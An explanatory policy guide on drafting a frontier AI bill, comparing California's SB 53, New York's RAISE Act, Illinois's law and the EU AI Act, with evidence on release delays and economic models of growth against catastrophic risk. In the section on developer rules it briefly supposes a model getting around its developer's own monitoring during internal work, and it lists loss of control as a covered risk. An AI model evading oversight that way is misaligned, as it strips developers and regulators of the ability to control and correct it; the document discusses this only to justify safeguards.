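# How to design a frontier AI bill: combining regulatory tools for safety and economic growth

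## What a frontier AI bill is and which tools it can use

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that places duties on the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its drafters usually want to reduce the chance of rare but very large harms, such as a biological attack carried out with expert help from a model, while keeping the economic gains expected from these models. California enacted such a law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own, and the European Union's AI Act also contains rules for these companies.

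### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Third Way, a US think tank, counted seven frontier models when it published its memo *What Are Frontier AI Models?* and noted that each new generation changes the list.

Legislators need a steadier measure, so they use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding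 calendar year. A company that has duties under a bill is called a covered developer.

Training compute is a rough way to identify frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, no Anthropic model crossed California's 10^26 threshold, although Third Way uses Anthropic's latest models as an example of the frontier.

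Few companies build such models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and notes that most major AI companies operate in California. CSIS attributes the concentration to the computing resources, expertise and capital required. China also has strong developers, including DeepSeek, which distributes open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot undo the release. In most countries other than the United States and China, a frontier AI bill would therefore mainly regulate foreign companies.

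### Rules for developers and rules for uses

Much AI regulation concerns particular uses. A rule on hiring software, for instance, places duties on the employer that uses it to screen applicants or on the firm that sold it. A frontier AI bill places duties on the company that trains the underlying model, however customers later use it.

One reason for acting that early is that some dangers arise before a model has any customers. A thief could copy a model's weights from the developer's servers, or a model could get around the developer's own monitoring during internal work. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use for this reason, and a rule on hiring or medical software would not cover these dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), arguing that statutes should regulate large developers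 as companies rather than regulate particular models or uses. They mention the handling of algorithmic secrets and monitoring for insider sabotage, which are matters of how a company runs itself. They contrast their proposal with two earlier bills, California's SB 1047 (2024), which regulated models, and Texas's HB 1709, which regulated uses.

The case for use rules is that the same capability can help or harm depending on who has it. Third Way reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave only selected organizations access to models with strong hacking skills, so that those organizations could fix their software sooner. Developers also cannot foresee every application, and a safety framework for catastrophic risks does not address harms such as a biased hiring tool.

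These arguments favor having both kinds of rule over choosing one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, treats frontier rules as a complement to rules on use. The EU put both in one statute, which distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose models, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes. A discussion draft in the US Congress would set federal rules for frontier development and leave most authority over deployment and consumer applications with the states, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

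### The tools

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes developers publish a safety framework: a written account of the severe risks they test for, their limits and their safeguards |
| Audits and outside testing | An independent audit checks that a developer follows its framework, or that the framework is adequate; pre-release testing examines the model before the public can use it |
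| Incident reporting | Makes developers notify an authority when a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm |
| Reach over foreign firms | Applies the law to companies or conduct outside the country's territory |
| Harmonization | Makes the rules of different jurisdictions the same or compatible, sometimes through mutual recognition (regulators accept each other's findings) or preemption (federal law displaces state law) |
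| Stop powers | Let an authority delay, restrict or withdraw a model |
| Liability | Makes developers pay for harm that their models cause |
| Incentives | Reward participation, for example with free testing or a safe harbor (protection from liability or penalties for meeting a stated standard) |

Legislators have mostly chosen the lighter tools. CSIS found four obligations in all nine frameworks it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. Shutdown requirements have had the least success. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has such a provision. California and New York both included mandatory outside evaluation in drafts and later removed it, while Illinois kept it.

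This pattern is much better evidence of what can pass than of what works. CSIS describes the shared measures as a minimum common denominator. Still, a disclosure law adds to what developers do voluntarily. The California Legislature found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 made the practice a legal duty and forbids materially false statements about it.

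Some of the tools depend on others. A published framework doesn't show whether the company follows it, so outside readers need an audit to find out. But *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, acknowledges that an independent private market for auditing does not yet exist. The proposal also calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a dangerous model. An authority would struggle to use that procedure well without facts from testing and incident reports.

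### Four ways a rule can affect growth

Compliance cost is the most visible effect. Developers must pay people to write frameworks, run tests and file reports. A disclosure law may add little cost for the largest companies, since Brookings judges that much of SB 53 codifies what they already claimed to do. But some venture capital investors worry, according to Brookings, that customers and funders will come to expect the same paperwork from start-ups. The UK government's 2023 study *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* also identified a risk to the many firms outside the AI industry that build AI products in-house. Broadly worded rules could impose substantial costs on these firms, which is an argument for a narrow definition of who is covered.

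A rule can also delay a model or keep it out of a country. A developer that faces a slow or expensive process in a mid-sized market may launch there months late or not at all. *From Turing to Tomorrow* gives this risk particular weight for Britain because it expects the economic gains to come mainly from applying AI, not from developing it. It warns that overly strict British rules could deny people the benefits while doing little to reduce risk worldwide. Another government's rules can also restrict access. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

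Investment depends on how predictable the rules are as well as how strict they are. White & Case's *AI Watch*, a law firm's tracker of AI regulation, points out that flexible rules last longer because regulators can adapt them to new technology. But that flexibility also leaves businesses unsure whether their plans will be lawful in a few years, which may make long-term AI investment harder to attract. A bill that leaves every hard question to a future regulator may therefore deter investment, even if its requirements look light.

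The remaining channel, adoption that depends on trust, can work in a bill's favor. If people and businesses hold back from AI because they doubt its safety, a credible rule could lead them to use more of it. The UK government study found that a rise in consumer trust could significantly offset the costs of regulation, though it described the finding as indicative because it had so little information. The California Legislature also declared that more information about frontier models would benefit public trust, but this is a legislative finding, not a measurement. The size of the effect is uncertain. A hospital might buy an AI system sooner because the model's developer had published a safety framework, but only if the hospital's managers knew about the framework and believed that someone had checked it.

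How much each channel matters depends on the place. Britain has many more users than developers of frontier models, so access and adoption probably matter more there than the compliance costs of a few large companies. California would lose more than Britain if developers moved away.

### The Oxford Martin report on the planned UK bill

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 and used the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative program, to promise a law imposing duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models (quoted in A&O Shearman's *UK AI policy developments and where next*). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, then convened experts to discuss how the bill could regulate effectively while staying narrow and friendly to innovation. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming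 UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) is the resulting report. It collects expert judgments, so its claims about growth are arguments rather than estimates.

Caputo and colleagues argue that a British bill must have an international scope because frontier developers are scattered around the world and their models cross borders easily. The convening focused on six means of international regulation, each with benefits and drawbacks, and Caputo and colleagues ask lawmakers to consider how to use them to achieve both safety and growth. The executive summary doesn't list the six means, but it discusses the trade-offs of several mechanisms.

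A frontier AI bill can regulate foreign companies directly. Caputo and colleagues think this is probably necessary for safety, but they warn against asserting too much power abroad. They suggest limiting the bill's reach with an effects clause, which applies a law to foreign conduct because of the harm it could do at home. Domestic law can also influence foreign companies indirectly, through what the report calls a "London Effect", by analogy with the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt one jurisdiction's rules more widely than they have to. This avoids many disputes over jurisdiction, but it works only if others choose to follow. A later comparison by CSIS gives some reason to doubt that they will, because it attributes the similarity of today's frontier rules mainly to the same companies, researchers and civil society groups taking part in several processes at once, and not to the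 EU exporting its model.

The report also recommends that Britain rely on credible safety assurances from foreign regulators where possible, although no state can build a system of such assurances alone. It recommends free evaluations and safety certification for open-weight developers. Open-weight models are cheap for consumers and small companies to use, but it is hard to attribute a later harm to the original provider. Free testing would bring these developers into the regime without excessive costs.

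The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that evaluates frontier models, would do much of the testing. Caputo and colleagues want to make it an arm's-length body, one with some independence from ministers, and they leave open who should enforce the law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the institute would have to grow significantly if frontier development spread beyond a few companies.

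The report argues that robust rules would help the British economy, because much of Britain's advantage lies in specialized development and in putting models to use. Rules at the frontier would place the burden on large international companies instead of domestic start-ups, and downstream businesses could deploy models without worrying about their safety. Clear rules would also be predictable, which partly addresses investors' concern about uncertainty. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the international companies will accept the burden and keep offering their best models in Britain, which depends on how heavy the burden is.

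The report also urged Britain to act early, while there was still relatively little international regulation of frontier AI. Three US states have legislated since then, but the British bill had not appeared by September 2026. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* still expected it within weeks.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, a form of EU law that binds companies directly without national legislation to implement it. Sources disagree on when California's SB 53 applies. CSIS says it applies from January 2027, but California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, lists it with the date January 1, 2026 in its record of the year's bills (Cal OES, 2025). The National Law Review also gives January 1, 2026, and adds that some provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, which may explain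 the disagreement.

New York's governor signed a first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and, according to Davis Polk (2026), the final version on March 27, 2026. The official text (New York State Senate, 2026) gives an effective date of January 1, 2027. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly) takes effect on the same day, but its main duties may start later. The engrossed bill, an earlier version titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the framework and audit requirements on January 1, 2028.

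U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, they and four cosponsors introduced the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government would not support such a ban but was "exploring" narrower measures.

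| Jurisdiction | Law or bill | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | In force since August 1, 2024 |
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026; some provisions from January 1, 2027 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 (Public Act 104-0538) | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
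| United Kingdom | No government bill as of September 2026 | Government "exploring" targeted measures |

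## Setting the safety goal and estimating the cost to growth

Before choosing tools, a drafter has to decide which harm the bill should make less likely and how much economic growth is worth giving up to do so. CSIS points out that the choice of risks determines both how a law protects citizens and how much it burdens companies.

### Defining the harm

California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Earlier bills used 100 deaths. CSIS reports that California lowered the number to 50 in the final text of SB 53 and that the other two states later did the same. The harm must also result from specific causes. Every US bill in the comparison covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. California added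 loss of control over the model itself, and New York and Illinois followed.

The EU's list is much wider. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes the death of or serious harm to one person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a violation of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which spells out how developers can meet the Act's broadly worded duties, also covers large-scale manipulation.

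The American definition describes a future event that a developer must plan for, while the European one describes an event that a developer must report after it happens. A drafter could therefore use a narrow definition for costly precautions and a wider one for reports.

The US definition leaves out many serious harms. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 40 people and cost $900 million would fall below both thresholds. So would a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, because the damage threshold applies to a single incident, not the total. A campaign of political manipulation might do great damage without killing anyone or destroying any property. California's vetoed SB 1047 was broader, with a lower damage threshold of $500 million and a category for grave harm to public safety and security.

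The EU list covers most of these cases, but it doesn't distinguish them by scale, so one death and a million deaths both count as serious incidents. That is reasonable for a reporting duty, since an authority wants to hear about small accidents before a large one happens. The list is less useful for deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost.

Neither definition includes an acceptable probability. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. A British drafter might fill part of this gap with a purpose clause such as: "to reduce the yearly probability that a frontier model contributes to an incident causing more than 50 deaths or more than £1 billion of damage." Ministers could then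 estimate that probability and Parliament could question them about it, although the clause would not set an acceptable level of risk.

However, the threshold is a minimum and shouldn't be used as an estimate of the harm the bill would prevent. The pandemics and infrastructure attacks that motivate these laws could be hundreds of times larger. The two halves of the threshold also don't match very well, since treating 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage as equally bad would value each death at $20 million.

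### How often regulation has delayed models

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organization GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), is the most direct evidence on how often rules delay a model's release. It covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares their availability in the EU and UK with that in the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

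The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. They attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three cases are in neither group. The total probably counts a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68.

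GovAI calls these attributions tentative and notes that regulation was not necessarily the only cause. The public record may also be biased. A company whose product is late may prefer to blame a regulator, and Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that global technology companies increasingly cite EU rules as the main reason for late launches. The record could also understate the role of regulation if a company keeps quiet about a legal problem. The figure of 56 is therefore a reasonable estimate, but not a measurement of what companies would have done without the rules.

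Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data to train models. Products that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text products. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the barriers were greater in the EU. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. This suggests that similar statutes can lead to quite different delays, and that early guidance from the regulator may matter as much as the wording of the duty.

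The delays seldom affected the best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could use the model through its programming interface on the same day as Americans. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share of the delayed and withheld releases, affecting about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

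Delays also became less common over time. GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026. Companies did limit some models to selected organizations, and GovAI suggests that US national security concerns, including export controls, may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Delays could have declined earlier because developers had built better legal departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, or because regulators had made the rules clearer.

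The study contains little information about the AI Act, whose effect on releases was still largely unobserved in May 2026. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any release, and *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) emphasises the contrast with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so they covered just ten months of the eight-year dataset. Enforcement was due to start in August 2026, after the data ended, and a company has less reason to hold back a model before it can be fined.

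Opponents of new AI rules have nevertheless used the overall percentages. In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and require tests. Smith (2026) argued against the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that "regulatory friction" was already delaying British access to frontier models and citing the figures of 7% and 11%. Those figures include delays unrelated to regulation, and the regulatory cases mostly came from data protection law, which makes quite different demands on developers than a safety test does. Smith's broader point, that Britain depends on foreign models and needs quick access to them, is still a good reason to care about delay.

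Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, made a similar argument on December 6, 2026. He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty because Britain might lose access to frontier models as a result (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The GovAI data can't confirm or refute this, because Britain had no frontier AI law during the period, so companies had no such duty to react to. The data do show that large American developers released about nine in ten of their models in the EU on time, despite a demanding data protection regime.

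John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, drew a more modest lesson, telling Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays to model access when they design AI rules. To do that, they need some idea of what a delay costs.

### What AI could add to output

The starting point is an estimate of how much AI will add to the economy. The OECD working paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci et al., 2025) estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The estimated gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller. The estimates are higher for the United States and the United Kingdom because they have large finance and technology sectors, where AI can do more of the work, and because more of their firms are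 adopting it.

The economists started with existing measurements of how much AI improves performance on individual tasks. They combined these with evidence on how much of each sector's activity AI could affect, then made assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt it. The range comes from scenarios of slow, medium and fast adoption.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee converted these percentages into pounds. It calculated that AI could add as much as £38 billion to output each year. These additions accumulate, so output would be £38 billion higher after one year, about £76 billion higher after two, and as much as £400 billion higher after ten. The £38 billion is 1.3% of a British economy of about £2.9 trillion, which matches the top of the OECD range. The bottom of the range gives about £12 billion a year.

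The conversion assumes that people work as many hours as before. If AI raised output per hour but some workers lost their jobs and did not find new ones, total output would rise by less. But the performance measurements came from models available in 2025 or earlier, and newer models can do more. The true figure could be above or below the range.

A more important limitation for a frontier bill is that these estimates depend heavily on how fast firms adopt AI. Much of the gain would come from firms learning to use models already on sale. An accountant who has to wait a month for the newest model can usually keep working with the previous one. The OECD figures therefore give a rough upper limit on the cost of delaying new models, unless progress in the models proves much more valuable than the paper assumed.

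The committee also links these gains to trust in AI, but it gives no separate figure for the effect of trust, and a drafter would be unwise to count on it. The committee adds that Britain could export AI assurance services, which test and check AI systems.

### What compliance could cost

Developers also face compliance costs, whether or not a rule delays a model. The British government tried to estimate such costs in a 2023 study of AI regulation. The study predates all the frontier AI laws and covered a much wider set of businesses, so its figures don't apply directly to a law for a handful of developers.

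Several features of a bill raise this spending. Developers have to assess more risks under the EU rules than under the American ones, and CSIS notes that the AI Act requires them to keep compliance documents for ten years. The other frameworks that require retention generally set the period at the life of the model plus five years. Requiring developers to hire outside evaluators adds fees, and requiring them to work with several regulators adds legal costs.

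A simple calculation shows the likely scale of compliance costs. Suppose a law covers eight companies, the top of Brookings' range for SB 53, and each spends £10 million a year on compliance, enough for about 50 people at £200,000 each. On these illustrative assumptions, the total is £80 million a year. Each company would have to spend about £390 million a year for compliance to cost as much as a month's delay to all AI use in Britain, which comes to £3.1 billion a year in the worked example below.

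For a law that covers few companies, delay is the main cost to worry about. But if a law only requires disclosure and never delays a release, most of its direct cost is compliance spending, and the main question is whether it will be extended to smaller companies that can't afford to comply. Before introducing a bill, a government should ask the developers it would cover how much they actually spend on safety frameworks and testing, and separate what they already do voluntarily from what the law would add.

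The effect on investment is harder to estimate. The GovAI study counted releases, not funding, so it can't show whether the GDPR also discouraged investment in European AI companies. To find out, researchers would have to compare investment in Europe and elsewhere before and after the rules changed. They would also have to separate the effect of the GDPR from that of other differences between Europe and the United States, such as the size of their venture capital industries.

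### Growth against the risk of extinction

Estimates in pounds work reasonably well for harms that an economy can recover from, but badly for human extinction. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses a small economic model to ask how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth.

In the simplest version, a social planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who acts for everyone, can switch AI on for T years and then switch it off and keep the gains. Consumption grows quickly while AI is on, but every year of use carries the same chance of extinction. The planner chooses T to maximize:

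Expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(T)

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, so e^(−δT) is the probability that humanity survives all T years. u(T) is the welfare people get from their level of consumption after T years.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, that the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and that a year of life is worth six times what a person now consumes in a year. Suppose also that utility is logarithmic, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Then u(T) = 6 + 0.1T. One more year of AI adds 0.1 to welfare but puts 1% of all welfare at risk. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

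0.01 × (6 + 0.1T) = 0.1

The solution is T = 40 years. By then consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. Markus Academy (2025), the summary of a talk Jones gave at Princeton, reports the same result and compares the growth to that of the last 2,000 years.

Most people would probably find a one-in-three chance of extinction absurdly high, and the result depends on assuming logarithmic utility, which has a relative risk aversion of 1. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and Jones shows that the answer changes sharply when it is 2 or more. At 2, with the other numbers unchanged, welfare becomes 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today, so even unlimited consumption would raise welfare only from 6 to 7. The same method then gives a stopping time of about four and a half years, with consumption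 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

If AI also produces medical advances that reduce mortality, the planner will accept much more risk, even when extra consumption has little value, because the gain and the possible loss are then both measured in years of life. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a discussion of the work, points out that Jones's lowest cutoff for acceptable risk, about 2%, assumes that AI does not reduce mortality, that growth is 10% a year against a baseline of 2%, and that the marginal value of wealth falls very quickly.

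Jones does not offer these numbers as a forecast, since the answer depends on quantities that nobody can measure precisely. His model also assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant, and that society can switch AI off at any time. A frontier AI bill exists largely because neither assumption is true. Testing helps measure the risk, and safeguards help lower it. In the model, a lower yearly risk allows society to use AI for longer. With a risk of 0.5% a year, the logarithmic version allows 140 years of AI use instead of 40, but the chance of extinction over the whole period rises to about one in two. That odd result is another reason to distrust logarithmic utility when everyone's life is at stake.

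### How fast to adopt a technology of uncertain harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) include the uncertainty that Jones leaves out. Their model economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old one and will keep suffering damage in proportion to the new technology's capability.

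Society learns about the risk by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it a little more likely that there will never be one. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten years without one, their estimate falls to about 27%, which is reassuring but far from proof of safety.

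A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − α)N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the economy's work. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and d is the damage. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value future output than present output, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

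Sectors with low potential damage should adopt AI first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until the estimated probability of a disaster has fallen. Under fairly weak conditions, it is best for adoption to start slowly and speed up later.

Surprisingly, the model also implies that when damages are large, faster growth in the new technology usually justifies slower adoption. Faster growth makes the future damage larger, and it makes a short delay less important compared with everything that comes later. In the last term of the formula, if the discount rate is 5% and the new technology's growth rises from 3% to 4%, the gap between the two rates halves and the discounted value of the lasting damage doubles. Over short periods, faster growth can instead favor faster adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one more quickly.

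In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct that. If a government can't set policy that precisely, Acemoglu and Lensman find that banning use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough can still improve welfare. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. This supports the view that a frontier AI bill should work alongside rules on particular uses.

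Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that their conclusion depends on this assumption. If regulators learn about harms mainly by seeing AI in use, faster adoption generally reveals problems sooner and lets regulators respond.

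Each argument seems right for a different kind of harm. A biased hiring tool does damage that people can notice, measure and correct, so real use is a good way to learn about it. But if a model can help someone make a pandemic virus, people need to learn this from testing before release, because real use would reveal it too late. Releasing an open-weight model is also close to the irreversible case in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

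### The break-even calculation

A drafter rarely knows how much a rule will reduce the probability of a disaster. It is easier to calculate the break-even risk reduction, which is how much the rule would have to reduce that probability to be worth its cost, and then ask whether a reduction that large is plausible.

Yearly cost = added output per year × (days of delay ÷ 365) × share of use delayed

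Break-even risk reduction = yearly cost ÷ size of the harm

Based on the £38 billion figure for Britain, a testing rule that causes a 30-day lag in all use of AI would cost about £3.1 billion a year (£38 billion × 30 ÷ 365). Output from AI is rising by £38 billion every year, so a constant 30-day lag would keep output lower by what Britain would have gained in those 30 days. The loss would continue for as long as the lag did, while a single delay that Britain later made up would cost much less.

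Now suppose the rule is meant to prevent a harm of £100 billion, a little over 3% of British output. (At £2 million per death, again an assumed figure, this equals 50,000 deaths.) The break-even risk reduction is £3.1 billion ÷ £100 billion, or 3.1 percentage points a year. A rule that lowered the yearly probability from 5% to 1.9% would roughly break even.

That is a demanding standard, because a 3.1% yearly probability means one such disaster every 32 years on average, or a 27% chance of at least one in a decade. If the probability without the rule is only 2% a year, preventing this harm entirely would not by itself justify a month's lag on all use. But nearly all the assumptions behind the £3.1 billion are on the high side, and other reasonable assumptions give very different results.

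| Assumption | Yearly cost | Break-even reduction for a £100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day lag on all use, high OECD estimate | £3.1 billion | 3.1 points |
| 30-day lag on all use, low OECD estimate | £1.0 billion | 1.0 point |
| 71-day lag on all use, high OECD estimate | £7.4 billion | 7.4 points |
| 30-day lag on 7% of use, high OECD estimate | £0.2 billion | 0.2 points |
| No lag, £80 million of compliance spending | £0.08 billion | 0.08 points |

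The share of use delayed affects the estimate most. The 7% in the table is the GovAI study's figure for Britain, which is a share of releases rather than of use. The share of use delayed in the past was probably lower, because Britain never waited for the top-ranked model. A future testing rule aimed at the most capable models could delay a larger share.

The size of the harm matters just as much. For a £1 billion harm, close to the minimum in the American definition, a 30-day lag on all use could never be worthwhile, because it would cost three times as much as the disaster. For a £3 trillion harm, roughly the size of the British economy, the break-even reduction in risk is only about 0.1 percentage points a year. If a rule makes several harms less likely, the drafter should add up the benefits before comparing them with the cost. For the largest harms, the calculation underestimates the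 value of safety because it treats a pound lost in a ruined economy as worth no more than a pound today. Jones's results for extinction show how much that assumption can matter.

Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily weaken the case for the rule. If AI added £76 billion a year instead of £38 billion, the lag would cost twice as much. But if the more capable models could also do twice the damage, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the break-even reduction would stay at 3.1 points.

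The calculation can also include Reynolds's concern. If developers responded to a British law by keeping Britain a year behind on all use, the cost would be £38 billion a year, which hardly any plausible risk reduction would justify. A 5% chance of that response would add £1.9 billion to the expected yearly cost. It is therefore worth asking developers which duties would lead them to withhold a model before the bill is final.

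Finally, delaying a model's release reduces risk only if testers use the time to find problems and the developer then fixes them. If a model is already on sale in the United States, keeping it out of Britain for a month does little to stop someone abroad from using it to make a biological weapon. The drafter should estimate the benefit of testing and fixes separately for each duty, and drop any waiting period in which no checks take place.

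## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A bill costs less if it covers fewer developers, but it reduces risk only if it covers those whose models could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, includes the choice of covered companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. Drafters have so far used five tests for coverage: training compute, training cost, company revenue, measured capability and designation by an official.

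### Training compute

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. According to CSIS, developers of models above 10^23 operations have basic duties on documentation and copyright. Developers of models above 10^25 must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models for the same treatment. California's threshold is 10^26, ten times the EU's upper threshold. New York adopted California's criteria in the final version of the RAISE Act.

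California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeds $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers can keep their transparency reports high-level, according to a California State Assembly analysis. CSIS describes the revenue test as if it applied to every duty, which omits the duties that smaller developers still have.

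Legislators favor compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. But compute is a poor guide to which models are the most capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in an article that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quoted the article's remark that many of the models used "considerably less", and added that the count includes the stages of training after pretraining. These models included some that advanced the frontier.

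The table sets Kaplan's statement beside the Epoch AI count that CSIS cites.

| Threshold | Covered on Epoch's count, May 2026 | Effect of Kaplan's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | About 18 models | Covers any Claude model between 10^25 and 10^26; the AI Office could designate smaller ones |
| 10^26 (California and New York) | Three models: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Most Claude models from 2026 are not covered |
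| 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Two developers: xAI and OpenAI | Anthropic is covered if it has trained one model above the line |

Anthropic may well have trained such a model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer and its safety framework a legal duty. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model below that threshold, however capable it was.

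Outsiders also have trouble checking who is covered. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them took fewer than 10^26. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, while Epoch counts two, and the difference reflects the same uncertainty. An authority that relies on public estimates could miss a covered developer or accuse one that isn't covered, so the bill should require companies near the threshold to report their compute confidentially.

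Even a company that wants to comply may not know which compute counts toward a threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several unresolved questions. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and the law has to specify whether the compute used to generate that data counts toward the new model's total. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so the law also has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, almost all the compute used to run it might count as training. Each ambiguity gives a developer a way to stay just under the threshold, and two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether the same model is covered.

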